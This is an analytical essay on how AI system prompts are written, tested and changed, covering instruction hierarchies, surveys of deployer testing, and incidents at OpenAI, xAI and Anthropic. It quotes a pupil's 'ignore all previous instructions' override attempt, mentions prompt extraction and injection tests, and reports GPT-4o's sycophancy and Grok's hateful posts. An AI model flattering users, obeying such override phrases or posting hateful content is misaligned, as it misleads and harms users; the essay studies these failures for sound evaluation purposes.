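# System Prompts: Whether They Are Validated Before Release, and How They Change Model Behaviour

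## What a system prompt is and what it would mean to validate one

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a language model receives before the user's first message. It may give the model a name and a role, the current date, a list of tools, a tone of voice and rules about what to refuse. It stays in force for the whole conversation, and the people who write it intend it to take priority over the user's messages, which are called user prompts.

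Most people who talk to a chatbot never see its system prompt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI publish theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not.

### Who writes the instructions

A model's system-level instructions usually come from more than one party. The developer, the company that trains the model, writes a first layer, and a deployer, an organisation that builds a product on someone else's model, adds a system prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), a study of bias, gives the example of a recipe service in which the developer instructs the model to be a helpful assistant, the deployer instructs it to provide healthy recipes, and the user asks only what to cook. All three texts shape the answer, but each party generally sees only its own, so perhaps nobody knows all the instructions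 behind a given reply.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave, turns this order into a formal ranking. Root rules come first, and no message of any kind can override them. Then come system messages, which only OpenAI can supply, then developer messages from the customer who builds the application, then the user's messages. Guidelines rank lowest: these are defaults that context alone can displace, as when a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. Text from a web page or a tool has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. Researchers call a ranking like this an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the ranking. (OpenAI's "developer message" is what most other people call a deployer's system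 prompt.)

Users can also add standing instructions in their settings, such as a request for short answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) counts these custom instructions, along with memory of past conversations, as features of the product rather than the model. Sources differ on custom GPTs, which are chatbots that ordinary users configure inside ChatGPT. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, place a custom GPT's instructions at the bottom of the hierarchy, whereas the Model Spec gives its builder the role of a developer.

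Root rules are not a prompt in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI trains its models towards them. Both Neumann papers describe developers embedding core instructions "during initial training", which conflates instructions in a prompt with dispositions learned in training. The difference matters for testing because a tester can delete a sentence from a prompt and see what changes, but nobody can do that with a disposition that training has spread across a model's parameters.

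### A worked example

The Model Spec illustrates the ranking with an example. In the prompt, a deployer tells the model to act as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil, giving hints one step at a time and never the full solution. The pupil presents a word problem, then tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve it.

With no system prompt, the helpful reply would be to write *w*(*w* + 3) = 40 and solve it to get a garden 5 metres by 8. Under the tutor's prompt, OpenAI wants the model to offer to work through the problem together and ask the pupil how to turn the description into an equation. The pupil's message doesn't override that prompt, even though it came later and the pupil claimed it had priority, because it has a lower rank.

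This is a statement of intent. OpenAI says in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it, and models often stop following the hierarchy, particularly in long conversations.

### Why an edit takes effect at once

A language model's output depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and on the text it is given. The system prompt is part of that text. Software places it before the conversation, and the model processes the whole sequence before it replies. Changing even one sentence of the system prompt gives the next conversation a different starting input but leaves the parameters unchanged. Retraining changes the parameters, which takes far more time and money than editing the prompt.

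Anthropic's *System Prompts* page lists three successive prompts for Claude Opus 4 between 22 May and 5 August 2025, the last two only five days apart. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, the page has had one entry per model. These prompts are used on Claude's website and mobile apps. Companies that use the same model through Anthropic's programming interface do not get them, so test results from one setting may not hold in the other.

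xAI moved faster still. In July 2025, after its chatbot Grok had produced racist and hateful posts, the company edited the prompt repeatedly within a week, and Neumann and colleagues reproduce the changes. On 9 July xAI deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims so long as they were well substantiated. On 12 July it added a line that again allowed politically incorrect answers on the same condition. On 15 July it added another, which told Grok to reason independently of the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The ease of editing makes a prompt a convenient place for repairs. It also means that a sentence nobody has tested can reach every user as soon as somebody saves the file.

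### What real prompts contain

Neumann, Pi and Singh have made the broadest survey of what system prompts contain, covering 1,309 prompts from nine sources. Only 32 came through official channels: Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft's templates for its Azure cloud service, and code from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The rest came from popular GitHub repositories, where enthusiasts post prompts they have written, found or extracted from chatbots. The researchers took repositories with at least 5,000 stars in July 2025, removed duplicates, and checked prompts against the underlying code where it was open. They call the collection indicative, not exhaustive, which seems right because it over-represents the prompts people like to extract and share.

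Most of the prompts (1,107) are "purpose-configured", meaning each sets up a chatbot for one job, such as teaching beginners German. The other 202 are "multi-purpose" and belong to general assistants or to adaptable tools such as coding assistants.

The researchers first coded 41 official or verifiable prompts by reading them line by line and noting each distinct kind of instruction. This gave 51 codes, which they grouped into seven themes. They then used the themes to guide LLooM, a tool that uses language models to propose and cluster concepts in a large body of text. LLooM returned 240 concepts from the full collection, and the researchers discussed and sorted them into a revised set of seven topics.

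| Topic | What the instructions cover | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| AI role and identity | Who the assistant is | "You are a writing tutor." |
| Capabilities and domain specifics | What it can do and what it knows about | "You can read spreadsheets but not edit them." |
| Communication style and structure | Tone, layout, adapting to the user | "Use short paragraphs." |
| Compliance, safety and security | Harmful content, law, protection of users | "Do not give dosages for children." |
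| Deployment and operation | Tools, date, technical setting | "Call the search tool for news." |
| Intrinsic values and principles | Objectivity, privacy, cultural considerations | "Present both sides of political disputes." |
| Response quality | Accuracy, relevance, completeness | "Answer every part of the question." |

Finally, the researchers had LLooM score every prompt for each topic, once for the whole document and once sentence by sentence. All seven topics appeared in both kinds of prompt, at similar rates except for two. Role and identity took up over 40% of the text segments in purpose-configured prompts and a little over 25% in multi-purpose ones. Deployment and operation appeared in over 40% of multi-purpose prompts and just over 20% of purpose-configured ones, presumably because a general assistant has more tools to explain. The researchers warn against treating these shares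 as a measure of importance, since an instruction like "be harmless" is short but important.

When testing a prompt, the variety of instructions matters more than the percentages. A few minutes of trials will show whether a model calls the search tool correctly, but an instruction to be objective is harder to test because people disagree about what counts as a correct result.

### How long prompts are

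System prompts also vary in length. The multi-purpose prompts in the collection average about 10,400 characters, while the purpose-configured ones average 2,841. The first figure is the mean of the published averages, weighted by the number of prompts in each source.

The leading chatbots have even longer prompts. Kevin Schaul's "See the hidden rules behind AI. Then use them to rewrite this article" (Washington Post, May 2026; described in RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI*, 2026) drew on prompts that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, had persuaded chatbots to disclose. They ranged from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek report on the article. Some of the rules seem meant to fix particular faults. For example, OpenAI's programming tool Codex is told not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures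 unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI apparently added this rule after users noticed that ChatGPT had become fixated on goblins.

*Claude's System Prompt* (2025) gives the length of an extracted Claude prompt as 16,739 words, and that of the ChatGPT prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini as 2,218. By July 2026, the prompt for Claude Fable 5 had reached about 25,000 words, or some 70 pages, according to AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026). Instructions for tools and memory account for much of the growth, while about 2,500 words of the prompt concern safety restrictions and the user's wellbeing. The trend is not universal. GPT-5.6 has a slightly shorter prompt than its predecessor, and the makers of Grok and Qwen keep theirs to a minimum.

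These figures need some care because extraction has become harder, as AI World points out, and a chatbot's account of its own instructions may be incomplete or wrong. Official texts also have gaps. Anthropic's nine prompts in the 2026 collection average 11,714 characters, or under 2,000 words, a fraction of what Johnson extracted. At least part of the difference arises because Anthropic's published version leaves out the descriptions of the tools, a point the Future of Life Institute takes from the software writer Simon Willison. An outsider who tests the published text is therefore testing a shorter prompt than the one in use.

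### Three questions for validation

Validating a system prompt means gathering evidence, before release, that it does what it should. This involves three easily confused questions: whether the model follows the prompt, whether following it has the intended effects without serious side effects, and whether the people affected want those effects.

Suppose a pharmacy chain adds a line to its customer chatbot's system prompt: "Be brief. Answer in no more than 40 words." The team asks the chatbot 1,000 sample questions and counts the words in each answer. Of the 1,000 answers, 990 are within the limit, so the model almost always follows the instruction.

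The line was meant, though, to get customers the information they need in less time. A woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner. The chatbot advises against it in 15 words and leaves out the signs of bleeding that should send her to a doctor. Other customers get answers with too little detail to act on, so they send three or four more messages and end up reading more than before. The team can't detect these problems from the word count and would have to compare what happens to customers with and without the line.

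Nobody has asked the customers what they want, either. Perhaps most of them would accept a longer answer about medicines if it came with reasons. Anyone the system affects is a stakeholder, including the pharmacists, who may never use the chatbot but take phone calls from people it left unsure. So the prompt has passed one test almost perfectly, but nobody has run the other two.

A prompt can also do exactly what its author intended and still be unwelcome to users. In one example in the Model Spec, a shop's chatbot is told not to mention other stores' products and to steer customers back to its own. This may suit the shop but frustrate a customer looking for the cheapest kettle. Requiring deployers to please every user on every point would be too strict. OpenAI gives them wide latitude, arguing that those who restrict users too heavily will lose out in an open market. But that argument relies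 on users noticing the restriction, and OpenAI concedes in the same document that they may not know a developer's message exists, so a customer who gets evasive answers could as easily blame the model as the shop.

### The claim under examination

Neumann, Pi and Singh write that model developers "rarely report systematic evaluations" of what their system prompts do, and appear to design and change them ad hoc. They therefore reflect their writers' preferences and values, and nobody has validated the prompts empirically with users and other stakeholders.

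An outsider can check the claim that companies seldom report tests of their system prompts by reading what they publish. But a lack of published tests doesn't show that companies seldom run them, or that they never consult the people affected. The paper partly acknowledges this, noting that developers do evaluate their models broadly and that those evaluations may pick up the effects of a prompt indirectly.

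The claim appears in the paper's background section, before the paper presents its own research, an analysis of 1,309 prompts and a survey of 109 users. The analysis shows what prompts contain and the survey shows what users say they want, but neither examined how a company decides that a prompt is ready. The claim may well be right, but testing it means looking at what development teams do before they release a prompt and at what the large AI companies disclose about their own.

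## How software teams test the prompts they write

Neumann, Pi and Singh made their claim about model developers, but deployers write most system prompts. Several groups of researchers have studied how deployers test their prompts. Nearly all the teams in these studies test in some way, mostly by hand, but few can tell how much of a good or bad result is due to the prompt.

### Ten ways to evaluate a product

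The fullest account is *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. They worked for organisations ranging from start-ups with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. Their products included a chatbot for municipal services, a voice interface for cars and software that writes up clinical conversations. Most were deployers, since they used an existing model through a programming interface and shaped it with prompts.

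The researchers sorted what they heard into ten practices. The last column gives the number of interviewees, out of 19, who described each one.

| Practice | What it looked like | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting user feedback | Thumbs up or down, watching people use the product | 17 |
| Working with experts | Lawyers checking legal answers | 15 |
| Turning impressions into criteria | Deciding that "useful" means saving money or raising quality | 14 |
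| Choosing metrics | Picking one number that colleagues will understand | 14 |
| Running automated tests | Text-similarity scores, LLM judges | 13 |
| Agreeing on aims | Workshops to settle what the team is measuring | 13 |
| Vibe checks | Trying a few inputs and judging by impression | 12 |
| Building reusable tests | Turning one-off trials into a standard procedure | 11 |
| Arguing for evaluation | Winning time and money for it inside the company | 10 |
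| Documenting methods | Prompt libraries, sets of reference answers | 6 |

These counts don't measure how often or how well anyone did these things. Of the 11 people who were trying to build reusable tests, most said they hadn't got as far as they wanted. The 13 who mentioned automated tests include several who only consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, which doesn't test the prompts they go on to write. Only three used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. Nobody ran the large standard benchmark suites on a finished product, and one engineer called such benchmarks close to useless for his purposes.

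These teams evaluated whole products rather than prompts alone. A typical product combines a model, a prompt, a user interface and often a retrieval system, which finds documents for the model to answer from. One data scientist working on tools for law enforcement came close to testing the prompt on its own. He tried a model by hand to learn what to look for, then generated a larger batch of responses with different system prompts, models and settings, and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate.

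The sample probably makes the field look better at evaluation than it is. The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, which would tend to attract people who already care about evaluation, and they relied on participants' own accounts of their work. Even so, one interviewee reported that some teams launch without evaluating at all.

### When a bad result doesn't lead to a fix

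Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning the results they collected into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap and trace it to two causes.

Sometimes a test result is too vague to show how to fix the prompt. One team gave its training chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers hadn't noticed this, but they accepted that she was right and that they had to act. They didn't know whether to change the instructions about tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

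In other cases the result is precise but has several possible causes. If a council's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a library, the prompt may have told it to answer from general knowledge when unsure, the retrieval system may have fetched last year's page, or the model may have misread the right page. The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, but rewriting the prompt is the obvious fix only in the first. A designer of municipal services described the same problem with scores, saying that a team that gets 4.6 out of ten without knowing why has little idea what to do next.

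Faults can also lie in the ordinary code around the model. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the tests of ten popular open-source agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks with tools. They focused on the code that handles the model's output, such as the lines that read a request for a tool and then run that tool. On average, the tests ran only 44% of those lines, with a range from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code. When the researchers planted small faults in this code, the tests caught an average of 34% of them.

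A fault in the code can look like a fault in the prompt, and a team that wrongly blames the prompt may rewrite a sentence that was working. Such faults are common enough to worry about. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that found 122 bugs in widely used agents, and the agents' developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the paper was submitted. None of this evidence measures how well teams test their prompts.

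Van der Maden and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how these components interact. That seems right for the council chatbot, but some of their interviews point to a different problem, which is that teams hadn't decided in advance what score would delay a release. One researcher asked her colleagues whether they would withdraw the product if it scored badly on groundedness (whether its answers rest on the documents supplied), and nobody would answer. Another interviewee said that when problems come to light late, everyone prefers to release the product and deal with them afterwards. The teams could have set a threshold without knowing what causes a bad score.

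The researchers recommend changing one thing at a time, measuring the effect and recording it before making the next change. They also suggest listing, for each component, its most likely failure, how the team would notice it and what the team could adjust. One interviewee already used a more elaborate version of this, system theoretic process analysis, which comes from safety engineering. His team listed the outcomes it wanted to avoid, turned them into requirements and linked every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken. The suggestions are sensible, but they come from a few teams' experience and related research, and the interviews can't show how well they work.

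### Edits that break earlier instructions

An earlier study by Nahar and colleagues found the same reliance on manual testing among Microsoft teams that were adding language models to their products. It drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. According to van der Maden and colleagues, the study found that the teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Microsoft has plenty of engineers and testing tools, so a lack of resources can't fully explain these results.

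For *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 developers about the last prompt each had written for a piece of software. Seventeen had the prompt in front of them as they talked. Some of the prompts were for chatbots, and others were for a single task such as generating code. Thirteen developers judged outputs by reading them and nine ran larger automated tests; some did both. One said that he tried a prompt by hand on three or four examples, then on 50 to 100 once he had a proper set-up, and that the larger number gave him more confidence.

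Eight of the 20 had seen a prompt get worse as they worked on it. Often the model had stopped following earlier instructions after they added new requirements. For one developer, a minor update to the underlying model broke almost everything, and the team had to rewrite many of its prompts. Software teams normally guard against such problems with a regression test, a fixed set of cases that they rerun after every change. But reruns cost money when each case is a paid call to a model, so one developer saved up small edits and evaluated them together. If the batch scored worse than the old prompt, he had to work out which edit was responsible.

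Each addition to a prompt can disturb what was already there, and long prompts probably suffer most from this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that about half of the deployed agents it covers have prompts of under 500 tokens, or a few hundred words, while 12.1% have prompts of more than 10,000 tokens. Interviews for the same study suggest that the long ones often build up over time, as teams add guardrails, exceptions and policies.

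In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects up to August 2024. Additions made up 30.1% of the changes and removals 8.8%. Developers normally attach a short message to each change they save. Only 204 of the 931 messages mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts".

A missing note is weak evidence that a prompt change wasn't tested. Most of these changes came in with new features, so a developer may have tested the new wording carefully but described only the feature. Still, whoever inherits the project won't know why a sentence is in the prompt or what might go wrong if it were removed.

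The researchers also looked for edits that made a prompt contradict itself. A language model flagged 205 candidates, and two of the researchers confirmed 15, or about 1% of all changes. One prompt contained an instruction to write chapters of a meaningful length, "not short", and a later instruction to "Keep it short!" Contradictions this plain seem to be rare, and a second reader could have caught that one without running the model.

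Better tools might help, though perhaps less than one would hope. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, drew up a list of 50 things that developers need to know when they change a prompt, then checked 72 research and commercial tools against it. No tool covered 16 of the 50. Even where tools existed, most developers found the information by hand. (This is partly the same evidence again, since the list draws on unused material from the earlier interviews with 20 developers.)

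### What the tests in public code cover

Tafreshipour and colleagues also tried to find out whether edits had worked by running the old and new prompts side by side in 101 projects whose developers had documented a prompt change. Only seven projects had test cases or example inputs that the researchers could use. That figure reflects only what an outsider could rerun. Many prompts had gaps that the software fills from a database or a user's message, and a company may well keep its test cases private.

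In a more recent survey, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars as of May 2026. They found conventional software tests in 87.3% of the projects, tests concerned with security or safety in 60.5%, and evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks in 49.7%. But only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection and similar attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that the model will obey them.

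Most of these tests check the code around the model. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests to make sure its software blocks forbidden sites. That block should work however badly the prompt is written. Even a test that mentions prompts may not check their wording. One project tests that its software puts a fixed header at the start of each prompt, before any files and the user's text, but the test would pass whatever the header contained.

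The evaluations come closer to testing the prompt. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has tests that give it a task and check whether it chooses the expected tools. A bad edit to the system prompt could make these tests fail, but so could a change of model. So perhaps half of these projects have a public test that might catch a bad prompt. The true share is probably lower, because Dai and colleagues recorded whether tests existed, not whether they worked, and their categories don't separate tests of a prompt's wording from other tests.

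The two surveys measured different things, so their figures of 7% and 50% do not show progress. The first counted projects with cases that the researchers could rerun for a particular edit, and the second counted projects with any evaluation at all.

### Are vibe checks good enough?

Twelve of van der Maden's 19 interviewees began with vibe checks, and one called them irreplaceable. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such testing is a necessary adaptation to the way language models behave, whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated it as a stopgap until there were better metrics.

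They argue that the usual alternatives rest on assumptions that no longer hold. A conventional test compares an output with the right answer, but a model may give different replies to the same question, and reasonable people may disagree about which is best. Familiar metrics also measure little of what it is like to hold a long conversation with the product. Someone who reads the replies can notice that they sound condescending even if nobody thought to test for that.

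A vibe check can be careful. One designer building a creative writing assistant ran nearly the same prompt for a series of characters, asked herself whether each reply would sound like that character if she read it aloud, and entered marks in a large spreadsheet. Another interviewee listed what he had liked and disliked in past outputs and turned the list into criteria for an LLM judge, but made the final decision himself.

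A study of people choosing between models gives some support to the argument. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, most of them technical. Of the volunteers, 82% had informally tested models on their own tasks, and 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

The researchers then rewrote standard coding problems to suit four imaginary users and had LLM judges compare pairs of models from each user's point of view. In one pairing, judged from a beginner's point of view, a model won 3% of the comparisons on the original problems but 77% on the personalised ones. Rewording the problems without personalising them raised its share to only 6%. The choice of test problems can therefore reverse which model wins, at least when the judge is a language model.

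This is a good reason for a deployer to try realistic tasks instead of trusting a benchmark. But a developer who tries a prompt on her own tasks learns how it works for someone like her, and her customers may ask about different things in different words.

The unpredictability that van der Maden and colleagues cite also makes small trials less reliable. If a product works only two times in five, as one of their interviewees put it, a single good reply is weak evidence that it works reliably. A handful of trials will expose a fault that affects most replies, such as the wrong language or an ignored format, but a fault that occurs in a tenth of conversations has about a two-in-three chance of staying hidden through four trials. One developer whom Liang and colleagues interviewed described thinking he had something really good, then trying it on a completely different set of inputs and finding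 it terrible.

More trials won't help if the tester doesn't recognise the fault. In the earlier pharmacy chatbot example, anybody could see that the answer about ibuprofen was short, but it would take a pharmacist, or a tester who knew something about blood thinners, to notice that it left out the signs of bleeding.

I think vibe checks help teams discover what needs testing but are a poor way to establish that an edit is safe. Van der Maden and colleagues might not object, since they want to help teams move from impressions towards systematic evaluation. But calling vibe checks "necessary" goes further than their evidence. The interviews show that practitioners keep using vibe checks and value them, but nobody counted the faults that the checks caught or missed.

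### Who does the judging

In a vibe check, the judge is usually a developer or designer, often the person who wrote the prompt. Because that person knows what each instruction was for, they can easily spot when the model ignores one, but they may also test only the kinds of questions they wrote the prompt to handle.

Experts can correct for some of this. Fifteen of the 19 interviewees worked with them, in arrangements that varied widely. Lawyers checked the accuracy of a legal product. For a retail product, interior designers began with interviews and workshops, then scored the system's answers on a platform built for that purpose. Three interviewees found specialists expensive to recruit, and one of them said that colleagues who filled in as testers found the work boring.

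Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users, but that figure combines early trials with feedback gathered after launch, so we can't tell from it how many teams asked anyone before release. Much of the feedback was a thumbs up or down, and six interviewees doubted that such simple signals were much use. A legal researcher pointed out that his product could go wrong in several specific ways, and users can't indicate which with a thumbs down.

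Teams learned more from watching people use the product. In one session, the model did something only roughly related to the user's request. The technical staff thought it was a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done just what he wanted, a reaction developers could not have learned of from reading the output alone.

Of the 20 developers in the earlier study, five asked colleagues to stress-test their prompts and six gathered feedback from users. Three found that their prompts performed worse for culturally diverse audiences once the software was in use.

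Even the teams that involved users mostly asked them to react to outputs. Users can say that a reply is patronising or unhelpful without knowing that an instruction shaped it, but none of the ten practices involves asking users what the instructions should be. None of them involves people affected by a product they never use, like the pharmacists who take calls from confused customers.

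## What AI companies report about testing their own prompts

Model developers' published accounts of their own prompts are a skewed sample, because developers have little reason to write about an edit that went smoothly. Most of the detail comes from explanations written after something went wrong. The cases can be compared by what changed in the prompt, what the company tested beforehand, who noticed the effect, and what the company published.

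### Prompts as patches for trained faults

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

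Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety checks, asked experienced staff to try the model in what it calls "vibe checks", and gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, a live experiment that compares two versions. The evaluations looked good and the users liked the new model. Some of the staff said it felt slightly off, but none of these evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

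OpenAI used the system prompt only at the repair stage. By Sunday 27 April, it could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model was misbehaving. It edited the prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a return to the previous model that took about 24 hours. OpenAI describes its tests of the model in detail, but does not publish the prompt's new wording or report any test of it. The edit may well have helped, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

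Neumann and colleagues cite this episode and Grok's to show that changing a system prompt can dramatically alter a model's behaviour. This episode is weak evidence for that, because training caused the fault and restoring the old model removed it, while the edited prompt was in use with the faulty model for only about a day.

In its first statement afterwards, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its system prompts and training, and to let more users try updates before deployment. In the longer account, it added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B test looked good. These commitments were about model updates, and OpenAI did not say whether a change to the prompt alone would go through the same process.

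A year later OpenAI again used a prompt as a patch, this time to curb Codex's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. A reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style had also favoured metaphors about creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Users had complained about earlier models' overfamiliar manner, but OpenAI added the new instruction in response to employees' tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex. It used the prompt because that model had started training before the company found the cause.

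Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* describes how outsiders soon found the instruction in the prompt, which OpenAI had posted on GitHub with the rest of Codex's code. According to in.gr, the instruction seems to have solved the problem.

OpenAI investigated the model's habit of mentioning goblins much more closely than the line in the Codex prompt meant to stop it. During training, it tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins with and without the Nerdy prompt. The mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the personality OpenAI was rewarding. OpenAI published no such comparison for the Codex line, but it did publish a command that starts Codex without the goblin instructions. Anyone can use it to run an ablation, a test that removes one part of a prompt and holds the rest fixed, by giving both versions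 the same few hundred tasks and counting how often each mentions goblins.

### Grok and the limits of review

At xAI, the prompt itself caused problems more often. In February 2025, users reading Grok's prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said the company had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that the system was working as it should. The system he described relied on the public to check the prompt after release. In a post quoted by Simon Willison, Babuschkin also said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation.

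Early on 14 May, somebody at xAI changed the prompt again, this time for the Grok account that replies to posts on X. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had bypassed its existing code review. The company restored the previous prompt (The Decoder, 2025), promised more checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

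In a code review, colleagues read a change before it goes live. This can stop an unauthorized edit, but reading a reasonable-looking sentence may not reveal how it affects a model's answers.

Over the holiday weekend of 4 July, xAI updated Grok's public prompt, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains what AI can do, linked the edit to an apparent shift to the right in Grok's answers in comments to Fortune (2025). Late on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code behind Grok's X account. This restored old instructions that the company had stopped using, and by the next morning Grok was posting hateful replies. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's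 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI blamed the old instructions, among them a line telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison noted that this line does not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. So, two months after promising openness, xAI had run Grok on instructions that were missing from its public repository, and anyone who relied on the repository to check Grok's prompt would have been checking the wrong text.

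xAI also explained one of the edits it made the following week. When somebody asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject, so xAI added the line telling it to reason independently. It said that it was monitoring the results and would adjust further as needed, in a statement quoted by Willison. Monitoring of that kind can catch a bad edit only after users have started receiving its answers.

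The *New York Times* made the most systematic comparison of Grok's answers before and after the edits, as The Decoder reports. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination. A comparison like this isolates the prompt's effect only if the tester uses the same model throughout, which matters here because xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. xAI could have run this fairly easy test before releasing any of the edits, and may have done so without publishing the results.

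### What a change log leaves out

Anthropic keeps a public log of Claude's prompts. Where one model has had several prompts, Anthropic marks the differences in bold, so outsiders can notice a change even if it causes no incident.

Neumann and colleagues noticed a change in the rules for creative writing by comparing two versions of a Claude prompt. The earlier version permitted sexual or violent themes, provided that the writing did not directly promote harmful activities. Within months, a new version prohibited graphic sexual or violent creative writing entirely. The log contains no test results for either version.

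So it is unclear whether the stories changed too. Claude may already have declined to write graphic scenes because of its training, in which case the new sentence made little difference. Or the sentence may have made Claude refuse to write an ordinary murder scene in a crime novel, which Anthropic presumably didn't intend. To find out, somebody would have to give Claude the same requests under both prompts.

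### A line that passed its tests

Anthropic has given a much fuller account of a single line in the prompt for Claude Code, its programming agent. It published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* in April 2026, after weeks of complaints that the product had got worse.

Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordier than its predecessor. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. The company tested the line internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, so it released the line with the model on 16 April.

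The earliest complaints dated from March, so this line can't have caused them. Anthropic traced those to a lower default for how long Claude reasons and a bug that made it lose its earlier reasoning. While investigating, the company removed individual lines of the prompt to measure their effect, using a broader set of evaluations than before. In one evaluation, this line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed it on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

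InfoQ (2026) attributes the miss to an evaluation suite too narrow to detect a drop of that size. Shorter answers may also have had a drawback that was easy to overlook, since Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. The pharmacy chatbot's 40-word limit had a similar hidden drawback.

The 3% figure should be read with caution because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give the number of tasks or say whether the score fell by 3 percentage points or by 3% of its earlier value. A team that tests many deletions on many evaluations will see some apparent drops by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared with two models. Anthropic also says that the line hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so removing it from a different prompt might have had a different effect.

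The lower default for reasoning, which was a setting and not part of the prompt, went wrong in another way. Anthropic correctly predicted from its tests that the change would make Claude Code slightly less intelligent and much faster, but misjudged which of the two mattered more to users. They noticed the drop in intelligence and said they would rather wait, so Anthropic reversed the change.

Anthropic promised tighter controls on prompt changes. It said it would run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and keep testing what each line does. It also said it would gradually release any change that might make the product less capable.

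### Removing most of a prompt

Three months later, Anthropic made a far larger change, removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its most advanced models, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The company had read records of its staff's sessions and found contradictory instructions, some from the system prompt and others from users or their files. It replaced an instruction to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line, with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

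Anthropic reports "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations", without naming the evaluations or giving any scores. The strength of this evidence depends on how small a loss the evaluations could detect, and in April the first set missed a drop that a broader set found. Some of the old rules were also meant to prevent disasters such as deleting files. If the shorter prompt raised the chance of a disastrous deletion from one session in 100,000 to one in 10,000, a suite of 3,000 coding tasks would probably not contain a single case.

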